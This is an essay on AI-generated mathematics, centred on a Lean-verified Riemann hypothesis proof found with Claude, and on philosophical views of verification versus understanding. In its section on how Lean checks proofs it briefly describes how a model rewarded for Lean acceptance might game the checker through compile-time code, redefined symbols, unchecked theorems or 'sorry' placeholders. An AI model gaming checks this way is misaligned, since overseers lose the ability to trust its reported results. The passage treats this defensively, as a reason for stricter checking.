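For decades number theorists have proved results on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis holds. They can now drop the condition without reading Alpöge's proof. A strict rule against relying on unexplained proofs would, oddly, require them to keep writing "if the hypothesis is true" about something they know to be true. Tao's test partly avoids this problem because it governs what journals should publish. It gives authors a reason to explain their proofs, but it doesn't forbid anyone from using what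 the kernel has checked.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues more generally for requiring understanding because nobody can separate it from usefulness. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply send mathematicians a question and take away the answer. This seems right for new uses of a result. It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because Riemann posed it in 1859 and number theorists have had a long time to work out what would follow if it were true. But they cannot yet apply the method of the proof to other problems.

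### How much understanding, and whose

Few of these mathematicians argue that a result must be understood to be true, but one version of the claim is correct. Somebody has to understand what a theorem says, even if nobody understands the proof, and Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Stanford symposium that checking the statement will remain a job for people. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan asked in The Indian Express whether a theorem counts as proved if nobody can understand the proof. But her technical reasons for caution were the familiar risks of kernel bugs and translation errors, and a person could check for both without learning why the theorem holds.

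Another question is how many people must understand a proof, and how much of it each must understand. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that mathematical understanding has changed before. He pointed out in Proofs and Prompts that the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry) takes up thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks it may likewise "take a village" to interpret what an AI system produces. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine.

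If shared understanding is enough, as it has been for human work, then Tao's test should let a group of speakers answer questions together. Mathematicians could then realistically handle very long machine proofs by dividing them up. Some of these proofs may also become much shorter as people study them. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page (Superinteressante, *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, 2026). However, each of Buzzard's 20 authors can explain part of the paper, whereas Alpöge could not yet explain the steps Claude had found when he released his proof.

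## The view that verified and understood results should be recorded separately

When mathematicians could confirm a proof only by reading it, they usually learned something about why the theorem held. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) calls this understanding a by-product of checking. A proof assistant can check a proof without producing that understanding, which is how Levent Alpöge could publish a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that neither he nor anyone else could fully explain.

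Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to release such a proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, disagreed on his blog, Persiflage (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). He thought Conrad's attitude belonged to a time when producing a proof required understanding it, whereas "now they are clearly two quite different things". He defended the release with an image borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library that holds every possible book. Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it, and now everyone could try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement. But he tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he ended the post by saying that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

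Terence Tao was more pessimistic than Calegari. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof, and that this way of working was like strip-mining, which leaves the land barren. Early signs support Calegari's view. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon traced a surprising link in the proof between prime numbers and elliptic curves. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions.

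### Why people should understand anything

Heidari and Mohseni propose a framework for managing the separation that Calegari describes. To keep their argument applicable as models improve, they assume that AI does the main work of science faster than people, with fewer errors and less bias. They then ask why people should go on doing science at all.

They argue that science should produce "durable collective human understanding". They define this as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, which its members show by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. It is collective because different people can hold different parts, as long as together they hold all of them. It is durable if each generation passes the ability on to the next. A perfect archive that nobody could teach from would be neither collective nor durable in this sense.

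They give three reasons for wanting this. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also helps a community foresee and correct failures, including those of its AI systems. And it lets a society govern itself, because people cannot contest what they do not understand.

They support the last two reasons by citing Evans and Duede's article *After science* (2025), which observes that AI lets people gain control over nature faster than they come to understand it. Suppose farmers spray their fields with a machine-designed microbe that doubles the harvest. They have more control than before, but if harvests collapse in the fifth year, nobody will know where to look for the cause. Control without understanding isn't always dangerous, since farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. But they did it slowly, and could usually go back to the old seed.

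Heidari and Mohseni turn these reasons into a test with two parts, both of which a task must pass before researchers delegate it to AI:

- Human understanding: the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- Human direction: accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Which steps of a research method a machine can take over depends on which steps give researchers their understanding. In a systematic review of a well-organised literature, researchers learn mostly from combining the studies, so a machine can find and screen the papers. In ethnography, the relationship between the researcher and the people studied is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the research.

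Heidari and Mohseni defend the second part against the objection that an AI that knew people's values perfectly would choose better questions than funders do. They reply that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The analogy is convincing for large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer research, but it would be a poor reason to debate every experiment. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate routine choices.

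### The four rules

In their terms, a verified finding becomes an understood finding once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Until then they regard it as only potential progress, although people may use it. They propose four rules:

- Labelling: a paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
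- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people decide to pursue.

Suppose an AI system proves that, on any railway network with 100 junctions, a certain procedure resolves all conflicts between trains within 50 rounds of messages (theorem A). Lean checks the proof, but nobody can explain why 50 rounds are enough. A mathematician then proves that two such networks joined together need at most 100 rounds (theorem B). She settles one network and then the other, using A each time. An engineer uses B to set a time limit in signalling software.

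The paper on A must say that no human can explain the result, and the paper on B must say that it relies on A. Everything that uses B must also repeat the warning about A, because Heidari and Mohseni want to stop unexplained findings from spreading through the record "looking understood". This includes the engineer's work, though the need for a warning is less obvious there. The engineer might think B is understood because anyone can follow its proof, but the mathematician can explain only why 100 follows from 50.

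The engineer learns from the warning that if the railway introduces a kind of train that A does not cover, nobody can say whether the 100-round limit is likely to hold. The warning doesn't mean that the software is unsafe. For trains that A does cover, 100 rounds will always be enough if the formal statements mean what people think they mean.

The priority rule puts A ahead of an unexplained theorem that nobody uses, because B and the signalling software depend on A. Suppose a funder pays a team to study A, and the team discovers that every round permanently settles at least two junctions. This explains the figure of 50 and shows that a network with 160 junctions needs at most 80 rounds. The engineer also knows to ask whether the new trains could stop a round from settling two junctions. The warnings on B and the software are now out of date, and someone has to remove them.

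### Who decides that a result is understood

Heidari and Mohseni would test claims to understand a result on occasions when researchers already have to answer questions, such as talks, examinations, grant panels and replies to reviewers. They prefer this to rules about how people use AI, because nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking a machine for one, but questioning can expose a false claim of understanding.

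Their own paper is a good example. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the definition and of the two-part test, and used Mohseni's outline to draft the section containing the four rules. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the text without Claude, which readers can check by asking them.

Questioning is a good test of one person's understanding, but it is harder to say when a community understands something. The labelling rule depends on whether any human can explain the result, while the definition of an understood finding requires members of the community who can explain, defend and contest it. The Riemann hypothesis shows how far apart these standards can be. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Kevin Buzzard said in late November that mathematicians did not even know why the theorem was true. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues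 at Anthropic published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). (Alpöge had by then said he was joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages.) Rubinstein explained the core argument in 15 steps, but his 265-page account still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz also describes two expositions of more than 1,000 pages each. AI did much of the writing, and people had not fully reviewed them. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page paper, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which made the logical core accessible, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

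Picking one of those days as the day the proof became understood would be arbitrary. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Tao places proofs on a range, from those people can read to those that exist only in Lean. Heidari and Mohseni agree that understanding is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label leaves out information readers need. A sentence such as "specialists can explain the strategy, but nobody can yet explain step 9" would be more useful.

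The label "verified" is also too broad. Heidari and Mohseni apply it both to a proof checked in Lean and to results that only the authors have validated, which is much weaker evidence. The label should specify how a result was checked. This matters most outside mathematics because, as the Hindustan Times points out, medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

### Keeping the labels honest and up to date

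Authors have a reason to exaggerate how well they understand a result if "not understood" looks like an admission of failure. Heidari and Mohseni accept that software can confirm that a disclosure is complete but not that it is accurate, which they leave to authors and reviewers. They expect people to report AI use honestly only if it carries no stigma, and they want universities and funders to reward explanation. Several mathematicians want similar rewards. Tao would give more credit for "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof of a theorem after someone has found the first one. Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that institutions have to change because people can now produce mathematical text without understanding it.

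Alpöge volunteered that he was not yet expert in parts of his own proof. That is encouraging, but people will read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis however it is labelled. A junior researcher with an ordinary theorem and a job application to write risks more by admitting this. AI companies are a further difficulty, because Heidari and Mohseni address universities, journals and funders and admit that the companies are not bound in the same way. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026, *Managing Verification Debt*) note that OpenAI's October release contained more than 700 manuscripts at different stages of verification, some of which later needed revision or withdrawal.

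Maintenance is the weakest part of the scheme. Under the four rules, nobody is responsible for removing the warning from theorem B once people understand theorem A. Celik and Al-Hashimi have a more detailed proposal for a related problem they call verification debt, which is the checking that remains to be done on a claim researchers have already started to rely on. Each research team would keep a map of its claims, assumptions and tests, with dates, named reviewers and links showing which items depend on which. If someone revised an assumption, every claim that depends on it would go back for review. AI agents could update the map, but a person would have to confirm each change of status.

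The same map could record who can explain each claim. But the scientific literature is far larger than one team's project, and someone would have to pay to maintain the map. Mathematicians can already do part of this when their proofs are in Lean, because software can list what a formal proof assumes. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof relies on three declared outside axioms, and an independent check confirmed that there are only three. People still have to check that each axiom matches the published theorem it stands for, and the list doesn't show whether anyone understands the axioms.

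### Whether the understanding has to be human

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) described hypothetical computers that could be "agents of understanding", but reported no evidence of any at the time. If such a system existed, why shouldn't its understanding count?

Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it, but this is too strong. A system that understood a drug could warn doctors which patients the drug would harm. This would serve the patients' ends even if no doctor understood the reason for the warning. Their better argument is that people need a way to check an AI system's reliability and aims without relying on AI. They concede that this argument would be weaker if researchers could show that AI systems reliably pursue human ends. Understanding would still be valuable for its own sake and for self-government,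 but those reasons may not persuade someone who cares only about cures and correct theorems.

Another objection is that scientists have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Most physicists could not derive the theory behind their instruments, and most researchers would struggle to do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually had the understanding, and anyone could question them. AI can take over both a task and the checking of it without any human understanding the work. They are right that this would be new. Separate records would also help to track this change, since a growing share of verified findings that nobody understands would be a sign that a field depends on AI.

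AI may also get better at explaining. The mathematician Levent Doğan asked why anyone should assume that it will prove theorems brilliantly but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) responds that it makes no such assumption and asks only that acceptance wait for the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni are less strict and let people use a verified result at once. They also count what a person learns from an AI tutor as genuine understanding. In pure mathematics, judging by the Riemann proof, the stricter rule might delay acceptance by only a few weeks or months, but in medicine people could die during the same wait.

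### What delay costs

Heidari and Mohseni's main answer to the objection that their framework would cause deaths is that it governs what scientists record as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors could prescribe an unexplained drug that had passed its trials, as they do lithium, while researchers worked out why it works. The labels themselves would therefore not delay treatment. Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining results takes money. A funder who can afford ten projects and uses three to explain drugs that already work will have three fewer to spend on finding new ones. That could be worth the money for a drug that millions of people will take for decades, but much less so for one that doctors are about to replace.

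The test for delegation can delay results considerably because it keeps people involved in the research itself. If AI could find an antiviral drug in a week, but researchers needed two months to follow and interpret each stage, the test would delay the drug by seven weeks. For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, which suspends the requirement for human understanding on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must agree through a democratic process, the researchers must disclose the suspension, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People would still decide which questions to pursue.

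A democratic decision might take longer than the emergency allows, although a legislature could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. Limiting the track to exceptional stakes is harder to justify. Cancer kills people every day without a declared emergency. If fully delegated research would find a treatment two years sooner, the deaths in those two years matter as much as deaths in a pandemic. Heidari and Mohseni would answer that a society that gives up understanding also gives up its ability to notice and correct mistakes. That is a good reason to keep enough people who understand cancer biology, but it doesn't show that they must follow every project. A reader could therefore adopt the four rules for keeping records and still reject the test for delegating research.

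## The view that results should fit accepted concepts

Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a verified result before anyone can explain it. People who want results to fit accepted concepts are more cautious, because they treat a poor fit as a reason to doubt the result. Which results they would exclude depends on what they mean by fit. They might demand:

- agreement: the result does not contradict theories that scientists already accept
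- expression: scientists can state the result in concepts they already have
- translation: with enough effort, scientists could restate the result in those concepts, even if nobody has done so yet

If an AI system designed a motor that was supposed to put out more energy than it takes in, any engineer could understand the claim, but it would contradict the conservation of energy. It would fail only the demand that results agree with accepted knowledge. A neural network might instead predict which patients will respond to a drug, using a pattern in their blood tests that doctors have no words for. The pattern would contradict nothing, but it would fail the demand that results be expressed in existing concepts. If a researcher later worked out that the pattern was roughly how fast one protein falls as another rises, that would show it could have been expressed in those concepts all along. In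 the meantime, doctors could still measure how often the network is right.

The AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors meet all three demands. Physicists can describe the designs and calculate their sensitivity using accepted physics, and Krenn and Champion note that people can verify such designs with tools independent of the algorithm that found them. Physicists lack only an explanation of why the detectors work. To exclude them, someone would have to demand that the explanation, as well as the design, fit accepted concepts.

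Carter expects people to need a "translation layer", software that connects human science with AI science, to turn AI discoveries into useful things such as therapies and materials. But his example of the diabetes drug metformin suggests that a little translation can be enough. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors need to know the dose, who should take it and what it does to blood sugar, all of which they can state in familiar terms.

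### Poor fit as a reason for doubt

The best argument for considering whether a result fits accepted concepts uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change the probability of a claim. Accepted theories have a lot of evidence behind them, and that evidence counts against anything that contradicts them. A claim that fits them badly should therefore have a lower probability before anyone tests it.

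Suppose, for illustration, that before testing, a claim that fits accepted concepts has a 50% chance of being true and one that does not has a 1% chance. These probabilities are easiest to update as odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If true claims always pass a test and false claims pass it one time in 20, a pass multiplies the odds by 20.

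A pass raises the odds that the claim that fits is true from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. The same pass raises the odds for the claim that does not fit from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. To reach 20:1, that claim needs evidence that is 1,980 (20 × 99) times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Claim that fits | Claim that does not fit |
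|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

How well a claim fits accepted concepts therefore affects how much evidence scientists need to accept it, but a poor fit does not justify rejecting the claim regardless of the evidence. Someone who treats fit as a strict requirement in effect gives a poorly fitting claim a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

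When a check is nearly conclusive, as in the last row, a claim's fit with accepted concepts hardly matters. Lean's kernel can provide evidence of roughly this strength that a formal statement follows from its axioms. But false passes limit how strong a check can be. If one in 1,000 false claims passes because somebody mistranslated it into Lean, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at most 1,000, and the claim that fits badly reaches a probability of only 91%. So a mathematician who is astonished by a checked theorem is right to reread the formal statement.

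Several weaker tests can together provide strong evidence. If three tests each multiply the odds by 20, together they multiply them by 8,000, which is enough to raise the probability of the badly fitting claim from 1% to about 99%. This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If one contaminated sample could produce all three passes, the second and third add very little evidence.

The argument is strongest as a case for requiring results to agree with accepted concepts. If doctors have no words for a pattern in blood tests, that is not much evidence that the pattern is unreal. Failing to explain a result can still be a warning, because faults often produce baffling results. If physicists are baffled by 90% of the designs that exploit a fault in their simulation and by 30% of sound designs, then their bafflement lowers the chance that a design is sound from, say, 50% to 25%. That is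 a good reason to check the simulation, but a working prototype would soon outweigh it.

How low the starting probability should be depends on how often claims that conflicted with accepted ideas have turned out to be true in the past.

### Kuhn on judging a rival framework

These calculations assume that scientists agree on what counts as passing a test. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that during a scientific revolution they often do not. He held that a scientific community works within a paradigm, and that its members learn theories, methods and standards together. When two groups defend different paradigms, each tends to judge the other by its own paradigm's standards. Kuhn thought such arguments could be very persuasive but could not compel anyone who rejected their starting point.

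Kuhn's main example was gravity. Many seventeenth-century scientists believed that a proper explanation described particles pushing one another by contact. Newton's gravity acted without contact, so by their standard it was no better than saying that a stone falls because falling is in its nature. Some rejected the theory for this reason, and others spent years looking for a mechanism. Nobody found one, but scientists could not do without the theory, so by the mid-eighteenth century almost all of them had changed their standard to suit it and accepted gravity as a basic property of matter. Kuhn did not think the new standard was higher than the old one, because Einstein later did explain gravity.

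If a machine-generated theory gives people reason to doubt that every explanation needs the usual kind of mechanism, a scientist who rejects the theory for lacking such a mechanism may similarly be begging the question.

Kuhn also gave a reason not to strictly require new theories to agree with accepted ones. A new theory that corrects a mistake in an old one must make a different prediction somewhere, so a rule against contradicting accepted theories would exclude every such correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Paul Feyerabend went further and argued that scientists should always welcome rivals to well-established views, because they may need a rival to show what is wrong with those views.

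People can accept most machine-generated results so far without changing their standards. Independent checkers confirmed Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis using fixed rules of logic, so even mathematicians who disliked how he released it did not have to change their idea of a valid proof. A chemist can test a proposed antibiotic by checking whether it kills bacteria, whatever theory suggested it.

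Kuhn's problem is more serious when people disagree about what a test should measure. Suppose an AI system sorts people with depression into five new groups that cut across existing diagnoses, and predicts which treatment suits each group. Psychiatrists who group patients by existing diagnosis might find the predictions inaccurate, while those who use the new groups find them accurate. Each side takes its own categories for granted when testing. They could still compare their methods by counting how many patients are well a year later, if they agree on what "well" means.

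### Kuhn's later version

Kuhn called rival frameworks like these incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. His example was mass, which never changes into anything else in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's. At low speeds Einstein's equations take the same form as Newton's, but Kuhn denied that this made Newton's laws a special case of Einstein's, because the symbols stand for different things.

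Many critics thought incommensurability made science irrational. Kuhn replied that incommensurable theories can still be compared, and he gradually narrowed his claim. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he and Feyerabend had claimed only that nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn's later view was that translation fails for small groups of terms that depend on one another. For example, Ptolemy's followers counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet, so "planets orbit the sun" made no sense in their vocabulary. They could not fix this by adding a word, because they had to replace the category of planet.

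People can nevertheless learn both vocabularies and keep them apart, as a bilingual person does. Kuhn did this as a graduate student, when passages of Aristotle seemed absurd to him. They made sense once he realised that Aristotle's word for motion also covered changes such as growth and decay.

If Kuhn was right, scientists might be unable to translate a machine-generated result into their existing concepts but still able to learn the concepts needed to understand it. Strictly requiring translation would then exclude some results that people could come to understand.

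Kuhn also believed that scientists share some values whichever paradigm they work in. In his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Consistency includes agreement with other accepted theories, so such agreement is only one consideration among several. It can also mislead. It favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus, because the physics of the time used a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. Accuracy did not settle the matter either, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died.

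Kuhn thought that, of the criteria for choosing between theories, accuracy came closest to being decisive. This favors a result that passes its tests, even if nobody can explain it. But such a result may be less fruitful, because scientists who cannot explain it may not know where else to apply it. Scientists could reasonably disagree about how to weigh accuracy against fruitfulness.

Some philosophers doubt that scientists can combine the values at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes an argument by Samir Okasha, who adapted a theorem about voting to show that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can turn rankings on each value into one overall ranking. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on simplicity; and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting values gives no winner. The Bayesian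 calculation avoids this difficulty because it takes into account how strongly the evidence favours a claim, which a ranking leaves out.

The philosopher John Norton objects in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that the word "values" suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. The Bayesian argument supports his objection for one criterion, consistency with accepted theory. Such consistency counts in a claim's favour because of the evidence for the theory, whether or not scientists care about consistency for its own sake.

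### Davidson on concepts that nobody could translate

Kuhn had written that scientists with different paradigms in some sense work in different worlds. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that people cannot make sense of a difference that large. He pointed out that Kuhn described old paradigms brilliantly in modern English, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cannot be translated. He suggested that Kuhn's scientists might be "only words apart".

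Davidson's argument against a completely alien conceptual scheme goes roughly as follows:

1. Two groups have completely different schemes only if neither can translate any significant part of the other's language.
2. To count something as a scheme without translating it, we would need some other sign that it is one. The usual suggestions are that it organises the world or that it fits the evidence.
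3. Organising something means arranging the things in it, as a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. A language that arranged the things we recognise would be similar enough to ours for us to translate much of it.
4. Fitting all the possible evidence amounts to being true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We do not understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true except by translating them into a language we know. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

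Conclusion: we cannot make sense of a scheme that is largely true but that we could not translate at all.

The last step is the easiest to doubt. Suppose an AI system writes pages in a code that nobody can read, and after each page it builds a device that works. People would have good reason to think that the pages contained truths about the devices. Davidson could reply that anyone who matches pages to devices has already begun to translate the code. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish the translation.

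Davidson had less to say about partial failures. If a friend points at a ketch and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently. The second is more likely if the friend can see the boat clearly. Davidson argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true, and that we can identify a difference only against that background of agreement. Even then, we need not attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

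A machine-generated result that passes a test cannot be completely untranslatable, because somebody had to know what it predicted to test it. Doctors who cannot describe the pattern in the blood tests still know which patients the network predicts will respond to the drug. Their inability to describe the pattern is a local gap in translation, and Davidson accepted that such gaps make sense. His argument therefore gives no reason to reject the network's predictions.

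Davidson's view raises a difficulty for Pierucci and colleagues, who look in neural networks for content that no human concept captures. A follower of Davidson would ask why they call it content when it could just be part of a mechanism that works. Researchers can test a network's predictions without answering that question.

### Nagel on truths beyond human reach

Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson had made reality depend too much on human minds. Terence Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, sets out Nagel's reply from *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A person with a permanent mental age of nine cannot grasp many truths that others can. There could be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above that person's, and they might understand things that we never could. Nagel thought it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what people can think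 about. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* calls his position radical realism, because it allows that future conceptions of the world may be beyond our present understanding.

Krenn and Champion similarly suggest that an AI system without human limits on memory and calculating speed might develop models that people can't understand. People look for simplified models partly because of those limits.

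Edward thinks Nagel shows why it is natural to believe in this possibility but does not answer Davidson's argument about truth and translation. He also thinks the two views are easier to reconcile than Nagel supposed. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign. The players explain on the board how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king and move, but cannot follow it and never will. A truth can therefore be expressible in a person's language and still be something that person cannot grasp. Davidson could accept that there are truths we will never grasp, as long as sentences in our language can express them.

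Edward's example is a better model than Nagel's for long machine proofs, such as the 200-terabyte one about Pythagorean triples, where length is the only obstacle for readers. That proof meets the demands for agreement, expression and translation, so only someone who also demanded understanding could reject it.

Nagel is probably right that some truths are beyond us, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains could grasp everything. But it is hard to tell whether a particular result is one of them. Edward distinguishes what a person cannot conceive now from what they could never conceive. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about it today but able to tomorrow. Physicists' failure to explain the gravitational-wave detectors in six months does not show whether they cannot understand them yet or never could.

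The possibility of truths beyond us is also not a reason to believe any particular claim, because a deep truth may look just like nonsense to someone who cannot follow it. The child at the chessboard needs other evidence. They could take the losing side and try every defence they can think of. If they are checkmated within four moves each time, they have good reason to believe the players, even though they still cannot see why it happens. If the players had instead made a claim that the child could not test, the child would have to rely on how often the players had been right before.

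## Certifying a theorem that nobody has followed

Mathematicians can test a proof that is too long or too strange to follow by having a program check every step, much as the child at the chessboard could test a claim they did not understand by trying every defence. When AI companies released several enormous proofs in the autumn of 2026, people argued much more about what had been proved than about whether the checking programs worked.

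### How Lean checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A function that doubles numbers has the type "function from natural numbers to natural numbers", and Lean will not apply it to anything else.

Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and the objects of that type are the statement's proofs. A false statement has no proofs, so its type has no objects. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that every natural number has some property is a function that takes any natural number and returns a proof that it has the property.

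Consider the statement "if p and q, then q and p". Its proof has to be a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. *Lean (proof assistant)* gives this one:

fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

Here hp is the proof of p and hq is the proof of q. Logicians call an expression like this a term. Lean's kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the pair, the term would have the type "if p and q, then p and q", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks a proof with a million steps in the same way, and nobody has to find the argument convincing.

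People rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that build terms, and one tactic can prove the swap above by itself. Tactics are complicated and sometimes have bugs, but a faulty tactic normally produces a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel also normally rejects faulty proofs in Lean code written by a language model.

Proofs also depend on axioms, and the Lean reference manual lists three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and one picks an object from any type that has at least one. Most mathematicians use all three without comment. But an author can declare any other statement to be an axiom, even a false one, and if the axioms contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them.

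An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning but treats the statement as proved, so the author can work on the rest and come back later. A theorem might depend on a forgotten "sorry" in another file, and Lean's editor would still put a blue double tick beside the theorem. A command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals this, because any "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom.

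Lean's manual divides proofs into honest and malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This applies even if the model intends no harm, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a file may find ways to get files accepted without proving anything. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, change what symbols mean and add theorems that the kernel never checks. The manual recommends stricter checks for such cases, and mathematicians soon needed them.

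### Proofs that referees could not certify

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. Hales had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a few thousand cases and used a computer to rule out each one that might have been denser than the pyramid. He sent the *Annals of Mathematics* about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

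The journal appointed 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify it, because they had no way to check all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

Hales wanted to convince the world that he was right (Computational Complexity, 2026), so he set out to write a version of his proof that a proof assistant could check. He and his colleagues finished it in 2014, after 11 years of work with the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The referees had found no particular mistake and the formal proof revealed no fatal one, but it removed a doubt that more reading probably would not have removed.

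Peter Scholze had proved a difficult theorem about what he called liquid vector spaces, but he still had "some small lingering doubts", so he asked Lean users to check it. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. So even before AI systems wrote proofs, people were certifying arguments they could not entirely follow. But Hales and Scholze had each designed their own proof and could say what every part was for, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first.

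### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple formula.

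Levent Alpöge described the discovery in a four-page note. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives his timeline. He started serious work on 6 October, tried several approaches, and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods. A day later he and Claude had a proof of a more general result.

According to the note, which thezvi quotes at length, Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas working together in a simplified problem, and he found the situation in number theory that most resembled it. He was following Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that are zero several times over at the same point. Differentiating a function reveals these repeated zeros, but there is no way to differentiate a whole number.

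Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to X would need a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge expected this idea to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that there were tens of moments like this, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

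On 20 November he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 modules (the separate files that make up a Lean library), which was too much for anyone to referee in the ordinary way.

### The four criteria

A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, issued a joint statement, which IT之家 (2026) prints in full. They certified that the proof met four criteria: the theorem statement is the right one, the library compiles, the code proves that theorem statement, and the proof is valid. Each criterion rules out a different way the 17 million lines of code could fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The criteria came from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide published nine days before the joint statement.

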